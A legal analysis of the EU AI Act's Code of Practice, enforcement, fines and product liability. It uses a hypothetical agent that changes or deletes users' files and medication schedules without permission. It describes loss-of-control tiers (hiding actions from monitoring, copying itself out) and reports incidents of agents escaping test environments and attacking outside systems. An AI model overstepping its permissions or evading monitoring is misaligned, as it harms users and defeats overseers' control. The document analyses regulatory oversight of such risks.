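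Suppose the company counted 10 unauthorised actions in one million test sessions. With so few events, the estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 is imprecise. If the events are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000 sessions, so the expected 200 events a month could be anywhere from 96 to 368. The interval does not account for the possibility that real users may have messier files than the testers did.

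The company next models how each risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity. It may express the result in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The AI Office can learn much more from a numerical range of expected events, but an injured person can also use such a range more easily against the company. The chapter therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, though it would be a poor sign if a company had figures and reported only a single word.

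Differences in method also make companies hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. These evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases. GovAI wants companies to give equal attention to programmes that offer trusted customers special access, because such programmes can materially change the risk.

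### Monitoring after release

Analysis continues after customers have the model. A company that sells a product built on its own model has to monitor the model within that product, so the company in the example must monitor the agent. The chapter suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, and examining the model's hidden reasoning. Since the company can measure how often the agent takes unauthorised actions in real use, it would look careless if it kept relying on the rate from its tests.

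The company must also normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules for disclosing faults, and it can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, which makes it harder for the company to hide bad results.

GovAI found limited visibility into how companies monitor biological risks and respond to warning signs. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Uuk noted in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically more difficult to monitor. If a model's written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing, companies that monitor it by reading that reasoning would need another method.

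### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The central decision, made under Commitment 4, is whether a model is acceptably safe. For each of the four mandatory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can add other measures, such as how often the model misbehaves. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must then justify treating a model that meets its criteria as acceptably safe.

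The company in the example might define three tiers for loss of control. At tier 1, the model can complete day-long tasks without supervision. At tier 2, it can hide unauthorised actions from the company's monitoring, and at tier 3, it can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Tests place the model at tier 1. The company also sets a limit of 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions, and the model stays well below it.

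The limit includes the safety margin the chapter requires, which must allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. Even if actual use produced twice the highest rate in the confidence interval, the model would stay below 5 per 100,000. But at the limit there would be 1,000 events a month, and the chapter does not specify whether that is too many. The company chose the limit of 5, and another signatory could choose 1 or 50 if it could justify it.

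If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If monitoring in June 2027 showed 6 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions, the company would break its own rule by continuing to sell the agent unchanged. Raising the limit to 7 would need a better reason than avoiding a breach.

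Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. She understates what signatories must tell the AI Office, since they have to justify their criteria and explain how they decided to go ahead. Her criticism applies more strongly to what the public can see, which may be only a summary, and to providers that have not signed the Code.

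GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a specific response. The Code already requires a general description of the safeguards for each tier, but a general description such as "stronger access controls" is harder to check than a promise to restrict the model to vetted customers. A specific promise is also easier to break, so a company worried about being sued might prefer a general description.

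### Adding safeguards

A signatory must use safety mitigations that keep systemic risks acceptable and work even when people try to defeat them. Examples in the chapter include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing the model first to a small group of customers. For agents, the examples include tools such as specialised communication protocols and ways to identify models. The signatory must also test whether its mitigations work, and the more its decision to go ahead depends on them, the more thorough the tests must be.

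Suppose the company considered having the agent ask the user to confirm each change or deletion. This would have prevented nine out of ten unauthorised actions, leaving about 20 a month, but test users found the prompts irritating and the company left them out. The Code permits this because the company had already found the systemic risk acceptable. The chapter does not require a company to keep reducing a risk for as long as it can easily do so, but a judge in a negligence case might start by asking whether the company could easily have done more.

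The rules on security are more specific and aim to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The company chooses which attackers to withstand, but must include insiders and outside criminal groups. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

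The chapter lists expected measures, including multi-factor authentication, strong encryption, background checks and sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it has to explain why in its Model Report. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

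Security failures tend to become visible from outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An escape shows that containment failed, but does not by itself show that the company was careless. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The chapter covers all three in detail, so a diligent signatory should have had most of the answers on file.

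### Filing the Model Report

In the Model Report, the company describes the model and its expected uses, the results of all relevant tests, and the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, it provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

The company must also justify in detail why it accepts the risks, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, these might include a rate above 5 per 100,000, or a new version of the agent that can control medical devices. If the conditions are vague, the company can claim that its justification still holds whatever happens later.

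The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late (1 February 2027 in the example), but the company must provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company must update the report if something materially undermines those reasons, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

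A Model Report is still the company's description of its own work. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Random samples and outside evaluators partly answer this objection, but the company chooses the evaluators, and the samples come from tests it designed or commissioned.

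Outside researchers have less information than the AI Office. Companies need to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive information. A lack of detail in a public summary therefore does not prove that the full report lacks detail.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires the company to decide who manages systemic risk, give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. It describes an arrangement in which a board committee oversees the process and the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives, and an internal audit team or similar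 body assures the board that the process works.

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. No other measure in the chapter has such a presumption. The presumption concerns only whether the company has followed Measure 8.1, so it differs from the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that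 it has practical effect. After comparing the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, it recommends priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The same methods can help determine whether the head of product may also be the executive who monitors the risk. The text says that the monitoring executive "must not" also run the business activities that may create it. But this is part of an arrangement that creates a presumption, so on the wording alone a company could choose another structure and defend it. The surrounding text makes that harder, because it lists staff who are independent enough to assess risks without bias among the signs of a healthy risk culture. The purpose also supports separation, since somebody has to be able to object to a release without jeopardising their own launch. Proportionality might excuse a start-up with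 few executives, but it would be a weak defence for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

Signatories must interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance. It is debatable whether a published report with recommendations counts as guidance, but a company that ignores the checklist should expect to be asked why. A poor allocation of responsibilities is also easy to spot, because the company has to describe it in the Framework. If the head of product in the example rejected the confirmation prompts and also monitored the risk, the two documents together would show that nobody independent had reviewed the decision.

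### Reporting serious incidents

When something goes badly wrong, the company has to report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Except in exceptional circumstances, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Days after the company becomes aware of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
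| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because a breach is more likely to spread while the company investigates. The company must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause.

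The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns as they become available. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting form that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The facts in the report may still be damaging.

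Companies must look for incidents themselves by checking sources such as media reports, social media and research papers. They must also tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting problems.

It is less clear how serious an event must be before a provider has to report it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for models with systemic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents might not have to be.

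OpenAI did report that break-in, but it filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May, and said the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been no serious breach to report. But a signatory that can neither confirm nor rule out a serious breach still has to consider whether one is reasonably likely.

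In the example, suppose the home user complains on 1 March 2027 that the agent changed her medication schedule and that she has been in hospital. On 8 March an engineer confirms that the agent made the change. The initial report would be due on 23 March if the deadline runs from the engineer's finding, or on 16 March if her complaint already made the agent's involvement reasonably likely. A careful company would use the earlier date. The €3,000 loss of her photographs probably does not amount to serious harm to property.

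The company probably does not have to report the shop's loss. The loss was more than twice the home user's, but it consisted only of lost sales, and an online shop is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The company should still record the event as part of its monitoring, since it came from the same fault.

### A fault that the Code allows

The company could meet every commitment described so far without fixing the fault. It tested the agent properly, gave the AI Office the figures, set a limit with a margin and stayed within it. Over a year, roughly 2,400 users would still have something changed or deleted without permission. Many would lose little, but a few would be badly hurt.

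This follows from the chapter's purpose, since signatories agree to interpret all its measures in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A risk can be small for society but serious for the person it affects, and only the risk to society decides whether the company may go ahead. The duty to report incidents covers harm to one person, but it applies only after the harm has happened. Even then, the company might argue that an injury it had predicted does not undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

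The Code was never meant to replace product safety rules, and companies have other reasons to protect their customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, which leaves companies free to do more. Following the Code can also help customers, since the company might never have found such a rare fault without a million test sessions. But once it has found the fault, it can no longer say that it did not know about it.

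### What the documents could prove

The company must keep its detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, which in the example means until January 2037. It must keep incident records for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. It must also be able to show the AI Office its key decisions and the reasons for its methods, but the chapter sets no clear retention period for these and doesn't require the company to store them in one place. The company could therefore still have its test results long after losing the record of why it accepted them, which would hurt it if it had decided carefully.

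The AI Office can ask for this material, and a court may order the company to disclose some of it to an injured person. The table shows how each document could help or harm the company.

| Document | What it could prove for the company | What it could prove against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its record of changes | It set limits before release and followed them | It broke its own rules, or relaxed a limit to allow a release |
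| Framework assessments | It looked for lapses and corrected them | It knew about lapses and let them continue |
| Test results and outside evaluators' reports | It tested the agent under realistic conditions | It knew about the fault before release, or ignored a warning |
| Model Report | It gave the AI Office the figures and a reasoned decision | It expected about 200 unauthorised actions a month and accepted them |
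| Records of key decisions | It considered other safeguards and had reasons for its choice | It rejected prompts that would have prevented nine in ten events |
| Monitoring records | The fault was as rare as expected, or it reacted quickly when the rate rose | The rate passed its limit and it kept selling the agent |
| Serious incident reports | It reported on time and dealt with the cause | The agent changed the medication schedule, and others had suffered from the same fault |

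## Showing compliance to the AI Office, and what adherence does to fines

The AI Office will usually see a provider's Framework and Model Report long before any judge does. Following the Code gives a signatory a recognised way to show the Office that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission can still conclude from the same documents that the provider broke the law.

### Demonstrating compliance and being presumed to comply

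The law does not presume that signatories to the code comply, as Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus confirms. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, Article 53(4) covers codes in one sentence and harmonised standards in the next, and only the sentence on standards mentions a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) is structured the same way for the duties on systemic risk. People often conflate the two sentences and mistakenly conclude that the presumption extends to signatories.

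The difference affects who has to persuade whom. Suppose the Commission doubts the company's million test sessions because the testers used tidier files than real customers have. If the company had followed a harmonised standard for testing, the law would treat its testing as adequate until the Commission showed otherwise. A signatory lacks that advantage: it can show that it followed the Code's testing measures, but the Commission then judges whether the tests satisfied Article 55.

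In practice the gap may be narrower than this suggests. The Commission must establish an infringement before it can fine any provider, including a signatory. It would also have to explain why it rejects a method it endorsed when it found the Code adequate, which would be hard if the company did exactly what a measure requires. But many measures call only for an "appropriate" or "state of the art" method, so the Commission has plenty of room to accept the Code and still object to how the company applied it.

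A harmonised standard would have limits too, because its presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses. Publishing one could also make the Code less useful. On a literal reading, even a standard that dealt only with technical documentation would end providers' right to rely on the Code for any duty in Article 53(1). It makes more sense for that right to end only for the duties the standard covers, so that the company could use the standard for its documentation and the Code for its copyright policy.

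### Complying without the Code

A provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". This requirement is clumsily drafted, as it applies to providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. It must mean providers who do neither, because a literal reading would include every signatory until a harmonised standard exists.

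The European Commission's FAQ on signing says that the Commission will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. The Commission says non-signatories have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these achieve compliance, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work.

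The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. Meta can estimate a risk with a different method and argue that it works just as well, but it may have to make that argument for each departure from the Code. A signatory only has to explain how it applied the Code's measures. The extra paperwork would be a small burden for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, so the main benefit of signing is probably that the AI Office assesses the company against a text it already accepts.

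Signing also makes lapses easier to spot, because the Code sets out broad duties as specific documents and deadlines. If the company in the example filed its full Model Report on 8 February 2027, a week after the Code's final deadline, the AI Office could see the lapse from the date alone, whereas a non-signatory would not have committed to that deadline.

The late report would break a commitment under the Code but not necessarily infringe the Act, and the Commission can fine providers only for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement. Still, a signatory that breaks a commitment weakens its easiest proof that it meets the corresponding duty, and it may need other evidence, as a non-signatory would. A week's delay would probably not matter much, but if the company had never tested the agent with real tools, it would probably have broken both the Code and Article 55.

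### Requests for information

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026), so the company need not worry that one country's authority will accept its use of the Code and another's will reject it. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. The model in the example is newer, so the Commission can enforce the rules from the day it is released.

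Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission edition), the Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they tell the Commission.

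Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may know this label from EU competition law, where they can leave a simple request unanswered and risk a fine only if they reply with incorrect or misleading information. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a provider that ignored one because competition law permits it could be fined.

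According to Mätzler, supervision was very cooperative before August. He took the requests to mean that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready, and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code has become the baseline even for providers that haven't signed it. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, so it can compare a company's answers with what employees and business customers tell it.

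### Evaluations of the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the Board. The Office can do this to assess compliance if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Good records can help a signatory avoid a compliance evaluation, since the Office has little reason to call the information insufficient if the signatory can answer every question from its files. This may be the most practical benefit of following the Code. Good records don't offer the same protection when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, because a well-documented model can still be dangerous. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio as a member, so one of the people who wrote the Code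 may also help decide when the Office should look more closely at a company that follows it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and it can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

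In the example, the evaluators could run the agent on realistic files and count the unauthorised actions themselves. Suppose they found 4 per 100,000 sessions. The agent would still be under the company's limit of 5, but the rate would be more than double 1.8, the top of the range suggested by the company's own tests. The company could truthfully reply that it had followed the Code's procedure, but it would still have to explain why its tests had underestimated the rate so badly.

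The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months, and the company can object if it thinks an expert is not independent.

The AI Office has few staff to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that does this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a similar figure for all the Office's AI safety staff. If 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has between two and seven people for each company. With so few staff, the Office has good reason to concentrate on companies it knows little about, which favours signatories. It also has to accept much of what signatories report without checking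 it.

### Corrective measures and binding commitments

The Commission can go on to request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative);
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

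Although these measures are called requests, a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The list does not include compliance with Article 55, so the Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can request particular safeguards. Yet it can request that the model be withdrawn without evaluating it first, provided that the request, like any other measure, is necessary and appropriate.

The Commission probably could not make the company in the example add the confirmation prompts it rejected. It would need serious concern about a systemic risk, and about 200 scattered events a month are unlikely to amount to one. But the prompts would have prevented nine in ten of those events, so a judge deciding whether the company took reasonable care could give them a lot of weight.

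A provider can offer to settle a case about systemic risk by proposing safeguards during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the safeguards binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Suppose a later version of the agent learned to hide unauthorised actions from the company's monitoring. The company could offer to restrict it to 100 vetted customers until engineers had solved the problem. Unlike a voluntary commitment under the Code, this promise would cover one risk in one model, and a Commission decision would make it binding. If the company broke it, the Commission could reopen the proceedings.

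The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, for example to health. It can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Providers may well challenge this power. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and blocking a model seems to go beyond that. The Commission would presumably reply that a fine comes too late in an emergency.

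### When the Commission can fine a provider

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act's relevant rules, failing to answer a request properly, not carrying out a requested measure, or not giving access to a model. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. A company that breached Article 55 despite taking proper care should not be fined, so a signatory's records of careful work are most useful for showing that it took such care.

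EU courts have applied similar conditions strictly. In Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities can impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. In Schenker (C-681/11, 2013), Austrian freight forwarders had fixed prices after a law firm's advice and a national court's decision led them to believe that this was legal. The Court held that they could still be fined.

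A signatory is in a better position than the freight forwarders because its reassurance comes from the Commission itself, which found the Code adequate. If one of the Code's measures turned out to fall short of Article 55, the Commission could hardly call a company negligent for following that measure exactly and reporting openly. This argument is much weaker for choices the Code leaves to the company. The company in the example chose for itself to accept up to 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions, so it could not blame the Code if that limit proved too high.

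Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Outside lawyers and experts working for the company can see most of the Commission's file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it continued over time. Each request for information restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If the company's infringement lasted until January 2029, the Commission might be able to fine it as late as January 2039. The Code allows the company to discard its test results starting in January 2037, but it would be wise to keep them longer.

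Downstream providers can file formal complaints, and the Commission must hear their views before closing a case that began with such a complaint. The home user and the shop do not have this right because neither builds anything on the model.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. For the company in the example, it is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, the maximum would be the same even if the agent had earned only €50 million in Europe.

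Adherence to the Code can influence the size of a fine, but it does not lower the maximum. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and what is proportionate and appropriate. Article 101 also requires it to consider binding commitments and commitments made in codes of practice, although a verb is missing from the official text ("shall also into account"). A company could challenge a decision that ignored its adherence altogether.

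Nobody can say how much following the code would reduce a fine, because Article 101 of the AI Act sets no percentage reduction or starting amount, and no case has been decided under it. In EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission's published leniency policy offers full immunity from fines to the first company to reveal a cartel, and a reduction of 30% to 50% to the next one to provide valuable evidence. If the company's finance department took 30% off the ceiling and budgeted for €420 million, it would be inventing the discount and treating the largest possible fine as the likely one.

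The Commission does not have to treat adherence as a reason for leniency. Article 101 refers to commitments "made", which includes those the company later broke. The Commission could regard a broken commitment as a sign that the company knew what it should have done. It would be strange to give such a company the same credit as one that kept its commitments and made a single mistake.

The GDPR has a similar rule, with the same uncertainty. A company can use an approved code of conduct as one element in demonstrating compliance, and adherence is one of eleven factors authorities consider when setting a fine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, accepts in its guidance that adherence can be a mitigating factor, and that a breach of the code can be an aggravating one if it is directly relevant to the infringement. The AI Act gives codes a little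 more prominence, because Article 101 mentions only a few factors and puts commitments in a sentence of their own. But accredited bodies outside the regulator usually monitor GDPR codes of conduct. No such body monitors the AI Code, so a signatory seeking a lower fine cannot point to an independent monitor's approval.

The table applies these rules to the example. Exposure to a fine depends much more on what the provider does after release than on the fault itself.

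| What the company does | Could the Commission fine it? | What the Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a rate of 1 in 100,000 and stays under its limit of 5 | Probably not, because the fault is unlikely to be a systemic risk | The Model Report shows that it assessed the fault openly |
| Sees the rate reach 6 and sells the agent unchanged | Possibly, if it has failed to reduce a systemic risk | It has broken its own Framework, so it would struggle to deny negligence |
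| Reports the home user's injury two months after the deadline | Yes, if the delay was undue and at least negligent | The Code's 15-day deadline makes the delay easy to prove |
| Tells the AI Office that the rate in its tests is the rate in actual use | Yes, if it was at least negligent | Almost nothing |

The maximum fine in the last row is also €600 million, even though the company may have broken no safety rule. A proportionate fine for one wrong figure would be far lower, but a company that has carefully followed the Code for years can still be fined for a single careless answer.

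### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their agents broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, so their cases are the first chance to see how much signing helps a provider after an incident.

On 6 October, the Commission defended the AI Act, which it had not yet used, by arguing that it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that three days later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day about incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

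Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The first round therefore reached signatories as well. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, but the two companies had not necessarily neglected the Code, since the Office may have wanted details that the Code does not require. Still, the "increased trust" that the Commission promises signatories did not lead the Office to accept whatever they sent.

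The main legal dispute is whether the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release covers the incidents. Lawyers told reporters in October that it does. Citing people familiar with the matter, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

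Much depends on whether and when the model under test reached the market. If it was already on the market, the exclusion is hard to invoke, because it covers only what happens before release. If the company released the model later, the Commission can argue that the company should have dealt with the risks from the model's development by the time of release. The hardest case is a model that never reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well, even if the agent attacks a real company.

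The companies' signatures do not settle the dispute. Under the Code, the companies agreed to guard against models copying themselves out of company systems and to assess risks during development. The Commission can hold these promises against them when it judges how careful they were. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope, so the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a promise about something the Act does not cover. The same limit applies to inspections. Stan wrote in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not expressly provide for this, so a provider could raise the exclusion against such an evaluation too.

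A company would take a bigger risk by using the exclusion as a reason not to answer questions. The Commission can request whatever information it needs to assess compliance, which arguably includes the facts that determine whether the Act applies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement. It would still have to present preliminary findings and hear the companies before it could fine them. If it entered into a structured dialogue with the companies, they could offer binding commitments.

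If the Commission fines either company, its reasons will be more useful to other signatories than the amount, because it would have to explain how it took the company's commitments under the Code into account. No decision has done this so far. People who suffered damage might also cite the decision in civil court, although Article 101 does not specify what weight a judge should give it.

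## Defending a claim for a defective product

The home user in the example can sue without waiting for the AI Office. Under the Product Liability Directive, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. If she proves all three points, the company is liable unless it can establish a defence.

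### Which rules apply

The agent goes on sale in January 2027, after the directive's cut-off date of 8 December 2026, so the new rules apply if the user's country has written them into its own law.

Germany has done so. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Bundestag passed the new act on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December its parliament had not received a government bill.

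If Austria transposes the directive late, an Austrian user will be worse off than a German one. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so an Austrian court would have to apply the existing 1988 act, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, so the Austrian user might have to persuade the court that it is, which a German user would not have to do.

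Models already on sale can also come under the new rules, because the directive treats software as a new product from the moment the provider substantially modifies it through an update. A 2027 update that turns a 2025 chatbot into an agent would probably qualify, since it changes the product's purpose and creates new hazards. However, unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is not substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in its initial risk assessment. A signatory that predicted the change in its Model Report could therefore argue that the old law still applied.

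### The model as a product, and its manufacturer

The agent is clearly a product, since the directive covers software however the supplier delivers it. The model alone is a harder case, because Recital 13 excludes information and "the mere source code of software", and a provider might argue that a model's weights are just a large file of numbers. This argument is weak for a model in use, because the weights do something only when a computer runs them, and the recital covers software that causes damage when it runs. Neither the directive nor the German government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), defines software, which leaves both open to new technology.

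The exclusion of information may matter more for chatbots. In KRONE (C-65/20, 2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed a harmful health tip. A provider whose chatbot gave similar advice could cite that case. The user could reply that the advice came from software that behaved unsafely. No court has settled this under the new directive. The home user avoids the problem because the agent changed her schedule rather than just giving her bad information.

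The company in the example developed the agent and sells it under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. If it had supplied only the model and a small firm had built the agent, the model would be a component. If the model ran on the company's servers and the agent could not work without it, the model might instead be a "related service", but the directive treats those as components too. In either case, the user could claim her whole loss from the company or the small firm, provided a defect in the model made the agent defective.

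The directive and the AI Act treat modified models differently. A business that fine-tunes a model with a thousandth of the original computation is far below the Commission's one-third threshold, so the original developer remains the provider under the Act. Under the directive, the business becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, regardless of how much computation it used. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service has arguably consented to the changes, in which case it remains liable for defects they introduce.

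If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are also liable. The directive defines a representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The representative that Article 54 of the AI Act requires seems to fit this definition, so a law firm that handles an American provider's paperwork in this role could be liable for injuries. The recitals mention representatives under product safety law, but only as an example. Anyone taking on this role should probably ask the provider for an indemnity.

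The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that charges nothing for its software may still be acting commercially if it collects personal data in return. The exemption also does not protect a business that builds such software into its own commercial product.

### Which losses count

The home user's medical costs and lost earnings result from a personal injury, so the directive covers the full €80,000. If her health insurer has already paid some of the bills, it can claim that part from the company. Personal injury also includes psychological harm, but only if doctors recognise and certify it and it affects her general state of health. Distress at losing her photographs would not qualify by itself.

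The €3,000 for restoring her private photographs counts as damage to data, unless she could have got them back for free, for example from a backup. The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property because the legislators feared too many lawsuits over data. The directive would cover damage to a laptop she used for both family and work, but not damage to photographs she used for both.

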